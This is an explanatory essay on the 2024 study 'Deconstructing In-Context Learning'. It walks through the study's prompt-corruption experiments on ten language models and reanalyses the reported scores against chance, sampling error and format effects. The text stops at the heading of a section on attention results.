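# Anna Rumshisky and "Deconstructing In-Context Learning: Understanding Prompts via Corruption"

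## The researchers, their question and the design of the study

*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) is an experimental study of how language models use prompts. Namrata Shivagunde, Vladislav Lialin, Sherin Muckatira and Anna Rumshisky, all of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, removed or corrupted one part of a working prompt at a time and measured how the scores of ten models changed. They reported that repeated text raised scores even when it was meaningless, and that larger models depended more on what the words meant. They presented the paper at LREC-COLING 2024, a computational linguistics conference in Turin. An Amazon Alexa AI research award to Rumshisky paid for part of the work.

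A language model is a program that continues text by computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. In-context learning means getting such a model to do a task purely through its prompt, the text it has to continue. The user writes an instruction, a few solved examples or both, and the model's continuation is the answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this systematically with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which in-context learning leaves unchanged. They called prompting "few-shot" when the prompt holds several solved examples and "zero-shot" when it holds only an instruction. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does not count the zero-shot case as learning in the traditional sense.

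In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Much of the later research addresses this question. False examples ought to mislead a model that learns the task from them, but a few wrong answers might do little harm if the examples mostly indicate which familiar task is wanted.

### The parts of a prompt

The study's prompt for sorting tweets by emotion opens with a task instruction, which describes the input as a tweet and the task as classifying it by emotion. The only allowed answers are Sadness, Joy, Love, Anger, Fear and Surprise, which together form the label space.

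Four demonstrations, or solved examples, follow. One consists of an input, the tweet "I am just feeling cranky and blue."; an inline instruction, the question "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?"; and the label, "Anger". The other three have the same structure and carry the labels "Sadness", "Joy" and "Love". The prompt ends with the test instance, "I feel so nervous for them.", followed by the same inline instruction, and the model has to supply the label. Shivagunde and colleagues call this complete, undamaged version the baseline prompt.

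The inline instruction occurs five times, word for word, so an experiment on inline instructions also tests the effect of repetition. The task instruction occurs only once, but in this prompt it is the only text that mentions Fear and Surprise, a third of the permitted answers. No demonstration has either label, though they are the correct answers for 32 of the 100 test tweets. Deleting the task instruction, or replacing it with random words, also removes these two labels from the prompt. This does not happen in the prompt for sorting news articles by topic, because its four demonstrations cover all four topics. "The effect of the task instruction" can therefore mean somewhat different things on different datasets.

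### From damaged models to damaged prompts

Rumshisky leads the Text Machine Lab, the language-processing group at Lowell, according to a short conference biography (ICLR, *Anna Rumshisky*, 2024). The group had previously used the same basic method on a model's internal components. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which Rumshisky co-wrote, examines BERT, an earlier Google model that researchers usually trained further for each task. Their version had 144 attention heads, components that set how much each token in a text contributes to the processing of the others. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making them weigh all tokens equally, then reran the tests.

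Disabling parts of the model sometimes raised its scores, by up to 1.2 points for a single head on a paraphrase task and by 3.2 points for the whole first layer on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Two heads had looked promising because their attention lined up with relations of meaning that human annotators had marked. Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task, so a pattern that looks like understanding can contribute nothing measurable to a model's answers.

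Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, made a similar point after surveying more than 150 studies. Many of these had found knowledge of grammar in BERT, but there was also evidence that its predictions stayed the same after experimenters shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues suggested looking instead for what BERT "actually relies on at inference time", meaning while it produces an answer. The 2024 study applies this question to prompts. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, who worked on it, already had some experience together of testing what models understand. Text Machine Lab's *Publications* page credits all three on *Life after BERT* (2022) and *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (2023).

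### What earlier studies disagreed about

The immediate motive was a pair of contradictions in the research on prompts, one about labels and one about instructions.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found, surprisingly, that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random picks from the label space lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. They tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations each. They ran every model in two ways, and so counted twelve models in all. The "direct" version chooses the label that is most probable given the input, and the "channel" version chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Other changes lowered scores more. For example, the direct versions lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words from outside the label space. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations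 mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of input and the format.

Junyeob Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, re-examined this on 17 classification datasets. They varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, y = β₀ + β₁s. The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. In their own set-up it averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

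Part of this conflict comes from the measurements. Min and colleagues headlined averages, which hide a dataset like the hate speech one, and on a two-label task random labelling leaves about half of the labels correct anyway. Kim and colleagues also noticed that the datasets with very low slopes tended to be those on which the model hardly beat guessing to begin with. That seems to me the most useful warning in this literature, 

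because a model that cannot do a task has little to lose when its labels go wrong. They found, too, that a more detailed task description made label errors matter less, and the prompts of the 2024 study are fairly detailed.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied instructions in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates for one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates asked the right question, some asked a misleading one, and some put irrelevant text between the two sentences, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. With a few examples to learn from, the models did about as well with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones, but far worse with templates that added no text. Most of the models learned by updating their weights on the examples; only GPT-3 learned in context.

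Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, reported that instructions helped considerably. They collected 61 tasks and the guidelines researchers had written for human annotators. They trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. BART scored 32 with full instructions and 13 without. They also tested GPT-3 without further training, but only with instructions, so their main comparison doesn't measure how much the instructions helped GPT-3.

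These two results conflict less than they seem to. Webson and Pavlick point out that Mishra and colleagues count solved examples as part of the "instructions", and that the task description alone helped GPT-3 only slightly. Shivagunde and colleagues leave out some of this detail. Their introduction credits Min and colleagues with showing that the meaning of labels is unnecessary for "zero-shot performance", although that experiment used 16 demonstrations and found that labels from outside the label space considerably reduced performance. They are still right to complain that earlier studies had changed different parts of different prompts, and that most had used either models below 15 billion parameters or closed ones such as GPT-3, which outsiders could not inspect.

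### The design

The researchers ran one set of corruptions on the same datasets across many open models. Structural corruption adds or removes whole parts of the prompt. The researchers began with the bare test instance and added the task instruction, the inline instruction and the demonstrations in various combinations. They also removed all the demonstration inputs, or all the labels, from the baseline prompt. Finally, they deleted the inline instruction from one demonstration, then from two, and so on to all four, but always kept the inline instruction after the test instance.

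Semantic corruption keeps a part of the prompt in place but changes its content. The researchers replaced the instructions with random English words, keeping the number of tokens constant. For the labels, they used either wrong labels from the correct label space or random words, and in the second case the original labels still counted as the right answers. For the demonstration inputs, they used random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In two of the models, they also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed through attention.

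Seven of the ten models are base models, trained only to predict text: GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J-6B, Llama-7B, Pythia-12B, OPT-30B, OPT-66B and Llama-2-70B. The other three had further training to follow instructions or hold conversations: OPT-30B-IML-MAX, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-chat. All ten date from 2019 to 2023, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

The paper compares "smaller" models (below 15 billion parameters) with "bigger" ones (30 billion and up). All four smaller models are base models, but three of the six bigger ones have had further training, so a gap between the groups could come from size or from that training. The set includes both the base and further-trained versions of OPT-30B and Llama-2-70B, which helps to isolate the effect of the training. OPT-30B and OPT-66B are the only two base models from the same family, so they are the only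 pair that allows a comparison of size alone.

The researchers took the task instructions and demonstrations from Super-NaturalInstructions, a much larger successor to the collection by Mishra and colleagues, and the inline instructions from the PromptSource library. They lightly edited both kinds of instruction. They used 100 test instances from each dataset, balanced across labels where the dataset had them.

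| Dataset | Task | Possible labels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | 2 | 50% |
| Medical Question Pair | Do two questions mean the same? | 2 | 50% |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical and meaningful? | 2 | 50% |
| COPA | Is the second sentence cause or effect? | 2 | 50% |
| Com2sense | Does the statement make sense? | 2 | 50% |
| Financial Phrasebank | Sentiment of financial news | 3 | about 33% |
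| AgNews | Topic of a news article | 4 | 25% |
| Twitter Emotion | Emotion of a tweet | 6 | about 17% |
| TriviaQA | Answer a general knowledge question | open | none |
| Mathdataset | Solve a school mathematics problem | open | none |

### How to read the scores

The study scores the eight classification datasets by exact match. The researchers cut the model's output at the first full stop and count it as correct only if what remains is identical to the expected label. If a tweet's label is "joy", a sentence explaining that the tweet sounds joyful is marked wrong. For the two generation datasets, the study uses Rouge-L, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer in the same order. In its usual form, Rouge-L would give the answer "Seville" about 67 out of 100 if the reference were "David Seville".

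These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they are based on exact match. Min and colleagues, like Webson and Pavlick, had the model choose among the permitted answers, so it could not fail by wording its answer badly. Under exact match, a model could judge every tweet correctly and still score zero because of its wording. When a score falls far below chance, the most likely explanation is that the model has stopped producing valid labels, which is a different failure from misunderstanding the task.

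The chance levels in the table, and the rest of the arithmetic in this part, are not from the paper; they follow from its label counts and sample sizes. The chance level is the score from always giving one valid label. Over the eight classification datasets it averages about 41%. Over all ten, with nothing earned on the generation tasks, it is about 33%, and that is the figure to hold against the paper's main averages. GPT2-xl scored 50 on COPA with the undamaged prompt, exactly what a program that always printed "Cause" would get. Its eight classification scores average 47.0, about six points above chance. (The paper's table that separates classification from generation gives 40.7 for this model, which is in fact its average over all ten datasets.)

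The scores are also subject to sampling error. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 items, this is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 points. For the average of ten such datasets, it falls to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. A conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, which is up to 10 points for a single dataset and about 3 for the overall average.

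Comparisons between two prompts can be more precise than this, because both are tested on the same items. Suppose a corruption changes whether the answer is right on only 10 of 100 items. The standard error of the difference is then about 3 points, compared with 7 for two separate samples of 100. The gain in precision depends on how many answers change, which the paper does not report. Its result tables also give no uncertainty intervals. Shivagunde and colleagues mention a jackknife method, which recomputes a result with one observation left out at a time. This method is usually used to estimate uncertainty, but they used it to calculate the means, and for a plain average it gives the ordinary mean.

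The study used one set of four demonstrations and one wording of the instructions for each dataset, and Shivagunde and colleagues acknowledge that other choices might change the results. They also used the same template for every model, which they note may have distorted the scores of the instruction-tuned ones. Removing either problem would take several sets of demonstrations and several wordings for each task, rather than more test items.

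## What happened when parts of the prompt were removed or repeated

### Adding the parts one at a time

Shivagunde and colleagues report results without demonstrations for four base models, which got almost nothing right. GPT2-xl averaged 0.9 over the ten datasets when the prompt held only the test instance, and 1.6 when it also held the task instruction and the inline instruction. GPT-J-6B, OPT-30B and OPT-66B averaged 4.2 to 4.7 with the test instance alone, and between 2.0 and 3.3 with both instructions added. The paper has no dataset scores for these prompts, so it is hard to say why the instructions lowered the averages of these three models. The low scores overall are easier to explain, because a base model can continue a question in many ways, for example with another question or a full sentence, and on the classification tasks exact match gives no credit for any of them.

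The four demonstrations made by far the largest difference, adding between 27 and 35 points for all four models. With demonstrations alone, GPT2-xl scored 28.1, OPT-30B 38.3 and Llama-2-70B 49.1. Adding both instructions gives the baseline prompt, which raised GPT2-xl to 40.7 and Llama-2-70B to 64.5. The table shows how many points each kind of instruction added to the score with demonstrations alone.

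| Model | Demonstrations only | Task instruction adds | Inline instructions add | Both add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 28.1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 34.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-7B | 40.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 33.7 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| OPT-30B | 38.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| OPT-30B-IML-MAX | 49.0 | 6.1 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 48.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| OPT-66B | 38.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
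| Llama-2-70B | 49.1 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 48.8 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 14.6 |

(For OPT-66B with demonstrations only, the paper has 38.6 in one place and 39.6 in another. The higher figure would take a point off each of its gains.)

Inline instructions generally helped more than the task instruction. "Deconstructing In-Context Learning" names OPT-66B as the exception, though the two were also level in OPT-30B. In five of the ten models, the difference was less than two points either way, which is small given that each average has a standard error of about 1.6. The inline instruction had a clearer lead of 4 to 10 points in the other five (GPT2-xl, Pythia-12B, OPT-30B-IML-MAX, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B).

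Shivagunde and colleagues take this as a sign that models benefit more from brief repeated text than from a detailed description of the task. But inline instructions differ from the task description in more than repetition. They also mark where the sentence ends and the answer begins. Without them, a demonstration from the grammar dataset CoLA reads "They drank the pub. No." In three of the datasets, they also list the permitted answers, as in the question whether the second sentence is "cause or effect of the first sentence".

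Llama-2-70B's scores suggest that instructions help in at least two ways. Without instructions, prompts for CoLA and Com2sense, which asks whether a statement makes sense, look almost the same because each example is a sentence followed by "Yes" or "No". Four examples give little indication of what "Yes" means, and the model scored about chance, with 49 on CoLA and 53 on Com2sense. The task instruction raised both scores to 72. On AgNews, the labels already make the task fairly clear, and the task instruction added only 3 points to a score of 58. The inline instruction added 25, probably because it shows where the article ends and the label should go.

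Adding the task instruction to a prompt that already had inline instructions left the average of GPT2-xl's eight classification scores at 47.0. The overall improvement came from the generation tasks, mainly mathematics, where the score rose from 3.6 to 14.0. The dataset scores for the prompt without a task instruction average 39.5, but the main results give 37.1, so one of the two must be wrong. According to the paper, relevant instructions helped both GPT2-xl and Llama-2-70B on all ten datasets, but in its tables Llama-2-70B falls from 67 to 64 on COPA and GPT2-xl falls from 18.6 to 17.0 on TriviaQA. Both declines are within sampling error.

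### Taking out the labels or the inputs

The researchers also tested the same four models after removing parts of the baseline prompt. Without labels in the demonstrations, the averages were 0.1 for GPT2-xl, 0.2 for GPT-J-6B, 0.5 for OPT-30B and 0.9 for OPT-66B. The models did worse than when given only the test instance, even though the prompt still contained the task instruction, four example inputs and five copies of the inline instruction.

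This is probably because such a prompt sets a misleading pattern. A blank line and then a new input follow each question, four times in a row. A model that continues the pattern gives no answer and scores zero, even if it could have classified the text correctly. The result therefore shows how strongly examples determine the form of the output, but it is weaker evidence about whether the labels teach the task.

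Removing the inputs did less damage. Each demonstration then had only the inline instruction and a label, so it no longer resembled the test instance, which still had an input before its question. The models scored 27.1, 17.0, 22.0 and 22.3, in the same order as before. GPT2-xl lost 13.6 points from its baseline, and the others lost about 24 to 26. All four averages are below the chance level of about 33, so much of the loss probably came from answers that were not valid labels.

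Min and colleagues had found that demonstrations that do not pair inputs with labels work about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. But in the 2024 results, the models kept between 40 and 67 percent of their baseline scores when the demonstrations had labels but no inputs, and practically none when they had inputs but no labels.

### Deleting the inline instruction from the demonstrations

In the repetition experiment, the researchers removed the inline instruction from the demonstrations one at a time but kept the copy after the test instance. Llama-2-70B scored 64.5 with the inline instruction in all four demonstrations, 64.6 with it in three, 62.7 in two, 62.0 in one and 35.1 in none. The first three removals lowered the score by a total of 2.5 points, and the fourth lowered it by another 26.9.

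The other models behaved much the same way. With the inline instruction removed from every demonstration, nine of the ten models scored 20 to 34 points below the baseline, while OPT-30B-IML-MAX lost only 8.7. The number of copies mattered much less as long as at least one demonstration included the instruction. Including it in four demonstrations instead of one added about 2 points on average, and changed the score by less than a point in four models.

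Shivagunde and colleagues also say that some models, such as OPT-30B and Llama-2-70B, can do better with only two or three of these inline instructions, but the tables hardly support this. With three, OPT-30B gained 0.2 points and Llama-2-70B gained 0.1. With two, both scored below baseline. GPT2-xl appears to gain more with three, from 40.7 to 43.2, but its dataset scores for that prompt average only 40.9.

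The researchers then repeated the deletions with random words in place of both the inline instruction and the task instruction, so the prompts contained no meaningful instructions. Llama-2-70B scored 48.2 when the random inline instruction appeared in three or four demonstrations, 49.2 with two, 37.7 with one and 0.7 with none. None of the ten models scored above 1.6 in the last condition. The authors conclude from both series that "the mere presence of repetitive text in the prompt" can raise performance, whether or not the text is relevant.

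### Repetition or a mismatch of format

The fall in performance from one demonstration with the question to none does not establish this, because the last deletion changes two things at once. It ends the repetition, and it also leaves the prompt without an example of what should come after the question. Every demonstration now goes straight from input to label, while the test instance still has a question after its input.

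Another prompt in the study helps to tell these apart. It has the task instruction and four demonstrations but no inline instructions, so no question is repeated and the test instance matches the demonstrations. Llama-2-70B scored 55.9 with this prompt, but only 35.1 when one inline instruction was added, after the test instance. The loss of a repetition can't explain this drop, since neither prompt repeats the question. Shivagunde and colleagues do not make this comparison, which uses two rows of their results, shown in the table below.

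| Model | No inline instruction anywhere | After the test instance only | Also in one demonstration | Also in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 30.4 | 13.3 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 37.1 | 22.6 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama-7B | 44.2 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 47.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 37.2 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| OPT-30B | 40.9 | 21.4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| OPT-30B-IML-MAX | 55.1 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.7 | 30.5 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
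| OPT-66B | 43.7 | 20.3 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.9 | 35.1 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56.5 | 29.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

The unmatched question lowered the scores of nine of the ten models by 14 to 27 points. Only OPT-30B-IML-MAX, an instruction-tuned model, improved, from 55.1 to 59.0. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-chat also had further training and lost 19 and 27 points.

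The benefit of repeating the inline instructions looks much smaller when compared with a prompt that has none. On average, models scored about 5 points higher with the question after the test instance and in one demonstration than with no question at all, though Llama-7B and OPT-66B scored slightly lower. The 5 points also include any gain from the meaning of the question. So a mismatch between the demonstrations and the test instance accounts for much of the drop.

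The individual datasets fit this explanation. On AgNews, Llama-2-70B scored 61 with no inline instruction, 1 with the question after the test article only, and 84 when one demonstration had it as well. Adding a question about the topic would not remove the model's ability to identify it, so the model must have been answering in some other form. GPT2-xl scored 0 on three classification datasets when only the test input had the question, although the chance level on them is 33 or 50. On CoLA, however, Llama-2-70B scored about the same with no inline instruction (72) as with the question after the test input only (71).

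The contrast is sharper with random words. Llama-2-70B scored 49.1 from demonstrations with no instructions, but only 0.7 when the prompt also had a random task instruction and random words after the test instance. The random task instruction can't be the main cause of the drop, because the model scored 48.2 with random words in place of every instruction, including those in the demonstrations. On average, then, repeating the random words in the demonstrations recovered the lost performance but didn't improve on demonstrations alone.

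Repetition may still help, and the random-word series gives this some support. All ten models improved, by 1.2 to 13.0 points, when a second demonstration received the random words. But each added copy also gives the prompt one more example in the format of the test instance, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of matching format, even for the first repetition.

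A better test would put a question in the same place in every demonstration but word it differently each time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison with the short cues that introduce inputs and labels, and scores were mostly higher when the wording stayed the same. Removing these cues from the demonstrations only lowered Llama-7B's score from 74.8 to 29.0, and removing them everywhere left no correct answers.

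Repeating a whole prompt avoids the problem because the examples and the test instance still match. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) counted 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests when models answered without reasoning first. The gain may depend on that condition. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised scores by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 with default prompts.

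### Valid answers and correct answers

GPT2-xl averaged 33.0 when one demonstration had the same random words as the test instance, up from 0.6 when none did. To show what kind of improvement this first repetition brought, the list below compares the model's scores on the eight classification datasets with chance. As before, the paper does not include the comparison with chance.

| Dataset | GPT2-xl | Llama-2-70B | Always giving one valid label |
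|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Medical Question Pair | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 33 | 34 | 33 or 34 |
| Twitter Emotion | 16 | 18 | 16 or 17 |
| CoLA | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| AgNews | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| COPA | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Com2sense | 50 | 49 | 50 |

GPT2-xl did exactly as well as a program that prints the same valid label every time. A constant answer explains these scores much better than random guessing does. Random guessing would also average about 50 on the two-label tasks, but the probability of exactly 50 correct guesses in 100 is only about 0.08, so the probability of this on all five two-label datasets is 0.08⁵, or roughly 1 in 300,000.

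A model could produce a valid label by copying one from the prompt. The random words before the missing answer occur in only one other place, just before the label of one demonstration, and copying that label every time would produce these scores. GPT2-xl's score of 0.0 on TriviaQA is also consistent with copying, since it would score 0.0 if it gave the same name in reply to every question. The paper does not print the models' answers, so copying remains a guess. In any case, GPT2-xl had gained the ability to produce a valid label, but these eight scores show no sign that it was solving the tasks. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, likewise attribute most of the benefit of demonstrations to valid labels and format, and the least to telling the classes apart.

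Llama-2-70B was hardly better on the same prompt. It averaged 41.5 on the eight datasets, about chance, compared with 53.8 from demonstrations without instructions. A second demonstration with the random words helped considerably on some tasks. The AgNews score rose from 25 to 77, well above both chance and the 58 from demonstrations alone. This is the strongest evidence in the tables for the authors' view that meaningless text can help, though the random words may have helped by marking where each article ended. GPT2-xl gained much less from the second copy and stayed at or near chance on most of the eight datasets.

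The two models differed more when the repeated words made sense. When the prompt had the proper task instruction, and the real question appeared in one demonstration and after the test instance, Llama-2-70B averaged 69.6 on the classification datasets, 28 points more than with random words in the same places. GPT2-xl averaged 44.0, a gain of 3.5 points, and was above chance only on Twitter Emotion and AgNews.

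## What happened when the content was replaced, and where the models attended

Because the semantic corruptions left every part of the prompt in its place, they avoid the mismatch of format that complicates the repetition experiment.

### Random words in place of the instructions

When random words replaced both instructions, GPT2-xl averaged 40.4, almost the same as its 40.7 with the real instructions. Llama-2-70B fell from 64.5 to 48.2, slightly below the 49.1 it scored with demonstrations but no instructions.

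GPT2-xl's average stayed level partly because its score on Financial Phrasebank rose from 34, about chance, to 58, which offset an average fall of 3.0 points on the other nine datasets. Llama-2-70B's largest change was also on Financial Phrasebank, where its score fell from 80 to 34. The model did worse on every dataset except TriviaQA, where the inline instruction is only "The answer to this question is" and the questions need little explaining.

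Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that adding instructions helps even when they are random words. With such instructions, nine models scored between 0.8 and 12.3 points higher than with demonstrations alone. GPT2-xl gained the most, but without instructions it had scored far below chance on three datasets, which suggests that many of its answers were not valid labels. On COPA it rose from 20 to 50, the score it would get by always printing the same label. So part of the benefit probably comes from the instructions marking where the label belongs.

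### Wrong labels and unrelated inputs

When the labels were wrong but came from the correct label space, nine of the models lost between 0 and 6 points, and Llama-2-70B lost 18.6. The authors infer that labels need not be correct. GPT2-xl's small loss is weak evidence for this, because the model scored barely above chance even with the undamaged prompt. The three models with further training, OPT-30B-IML-MAX, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-chat, are better evidence, because they all scored above 60 with the undamaged prompt and still lost no more than 6 points.

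On the five two-label datasets, a wrong label is the opposite of the right one, so a model that learned the task from wrongly labeled demonstrations would answer backwards and score far below chance. Even Llama-2-70B's classification average, which was 72.3 with correct labels, fell by 18.6 points to about 54, still well above the chance level of 41. It seems to have followed the false examples some of the time.

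Replacing the demonstration inputs with random web sentences also did little harm to most models. GPT2-xl gained 1.0 point, while GPT-J-6B, OPT-30B and OPT-66B lost 1.9, 1.0 and 5.2 points. Deleting the inputs had lowered these four models' scores by 13.6 to about 26 points, so most of the inputs' benefit came from having some text in the right position.

On AgNews, GPT2-xl scored 63 when the four demonstrations paired random sentences with news topics, compared with 58 when they contained real articles. Random sentences cannot teach a model what makes an article a sports story, so GPT2-xl must have been recognising the task more than learning it from the demonstrations, using the task instruction and what it had already learned about words such as "Sports".

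Llama-2-70B was again the exception and fell to 50.5. The paper's text gives this drop as 18%, but its results table shows 14.0 points. Over a third of the loss came from AgNews, where the score fell from 86 to 35, and the mathematics score fell from 24.3 to 9.2. The replacement also broke the link between input and label, so these losses do not show that the model needed inputs of the right kind. A random sentence labelled "Sports" is usually mislabelled as well as irrelevant. Since wrong labels on real inputs also hurt Llama-2-70B more than any other model, the broken link may be the main cause.

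### Random words as labels

When random words replaced the labels, nine models scored between 1.2 and 7.9. "Deconstructing In-Context Learning" takes this as evidence that labels must come from the label space. But the study still counted the original labels as the right answers. If the demonstrations label angry tweets "harbour", a model that follows them and answers "harbour" for the next angry tweet scores zero. The scores therefore cannot distinguish it from a model that has lost track of the task.

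They do show which part of the prompt prevailed when the instruction and the demonstrations conflicted. On most of the classification datasets, the task instruction still listed the permitted answers while the demonstrations used other words, and nearly all the models stopped giving the permitted answers. Min and colleagues made their models choose among the permitted answers and found that random-word labels lowered performance by only 5 to 16 points, so much of the collapse in the 2024 study probably comes from the scoring.

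OPT-30B-IML-MAX still scored 46.5, probably because of its training, which Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT-IML*. They trained Meta's OPT models on a collection of almost 2,000 tasks, and calculated the error only on the answers, not on the instructions or inputs. The collection includes Super-NaturalInstructions and PromptSource, from which Shivagunde and colleagues took their prompts. Iyer and colleagues kept some tasks out of the training of the ordinary OPT-IML models for later testing, but the "Max" version was "trained on all ~2000 tasks", according to its model card on Hugging Face.

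The code that Shivagunde and colleagues released lists all ten test datasets under their Super-NaturalInstructions task names, so OPT-30B-IML-MAX had probably been trained on these tasks with their proper labels, perhaps even on some of the test items. That would explain why it often gave the proper label when the demonstrations did not. It could also explain why it scored 67.7 with the uncorrupted prompt, the highest of the ten models and above three more than twice its size. Further training alone does not produce this exception, since Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-chat also had further training but scored 3.8 and 7.9 with random-word labels.

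### Are larger models more sensitive to meaning?

One of the paper's three main conclusions is that larger models are more sensitive to the meaning of the prompt. The group averages are consistent with this. With random-word instructions, the four models below 15 billion parameters lost an average of 1.0 point, and the six larger models lost 10.8. The table lists each model's loss, calculated from the paper's results.

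| Model | Further training | Score with undamaged prompt | Lost with random-word instructions | Lost with unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | no | 40.7 | 0.3 | gained 1.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | no | 42.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-7B | no | 47.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-12B | no | 38.9 | gained 0.4 | 0.8 |
| OPT-30B | no | 45.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| OPT-30B-IML-MAX | yes | 67.7 | 17.9 | 0.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | yes | 61.7 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
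| OPT-66B | no | 45.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | no | 64.5 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | yes | 63.4 | 10.7 | 6.0 |

Model size alone does not explain this pattern. OPT-66B has more than nine times as many parameters as Llama-7B, yet they lost about the same with random-word instructions, 3.3 and 2.9 points respectively. OPT-66B lost less than the smaller OPT-30B with random-word instructions but more with unrelated inputs.

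Training made a bigger difference at a fixed size. Random-word instructions lowered OPT-30B's score by 5.1 points and that of its instruction-tuned version, OPT-30B-IML-MAX, by 17.9. Shivagunde and colleagues do not make this comparison, though both figures follow from their results. The comparison needs some caution because the tuned model had probably been trained on the original instructions or close variants of them, so random words would remove familiar wording as well as meaning. In the other pair, Llama-2-70B lost 16.3 points and its chat version lost 10.7, so further training does not always make a model depend more on its instructions.

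The losses follow the models' starting scores much more closely than their sizes. The four models that scored above 60 with the undamaged prompt lost between 10.7 and 17.9 points when random words replaced their instructions, while none of the six that scored below 48 lost more than 5.1. This is partly because a model that gains little from an instruction can't lose much without it. It also weakens the conclusion about size, because most of the larger models in this set were better at the tasks for reasons that include their training data and further training.

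Bai and colleagues compared models within one family, replacing the short cues that introduce inputs and answers with the same random text in every demonstration. Llama-7B fell from 74.8 to 15.5, Llama-13B from 70.4 to 49.3, and Llama-33B from 81.6 to 68.2, so the largest model lost the least. The larger models may just have been better at keeping to the format. Llama-7B scored only 11.4 on a two-label sentiment dataset, so it must often have given answers that were not valid labels. The results therefore don't show that larger models depend less on meaning.

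### How the researchers measured attention

Shivagunde and colleagues also looked inside GPT-J-6B and OPT-30B to find which parts of the prompt contributed most to the answer. Both models consist of a stack of layers, and each layer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Attention is the step that lets one position draw on the vectors of others. It adds up a contribution from each token j:

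y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the token's vector, f is a transformation that the model learned in training, and αⱼ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weights for one position add up to 1.

Earlier studies, including the 2019 work on BERT by Rumshisky's group, had mostly looked at the attention weights alone. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a token with a large weight contributes little if its transformed vector is short. For example, a token with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while one with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6. They proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the product of the weight and the vector, ‖αf(x)‖.

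The correction mattered most for separators. BERT marks the end of each passage with a special token, and many attention heads give this token a very large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its transformed vector tended to be short where its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributed little. They suggest that a head gives weight to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

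The 2024 study used this norm to measure how much every other token in the prompt contributed to the last token, the position from which the model produces its answer. The researchers averaged each token's norms over all layers, and then over the tokens in each part of the prompt.

The last average describes a typical token, not the part as a whole. If each of 50 tokens in a task instruction contributed 1 unit and each of two line breaks contributed 5, the line breaks would rank first, even though the instruction contributed 50 units in total and the line breaks only 10. Norms also ignore direction, so two contributions that cancel each other out both count in full.

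### What the two models attended to

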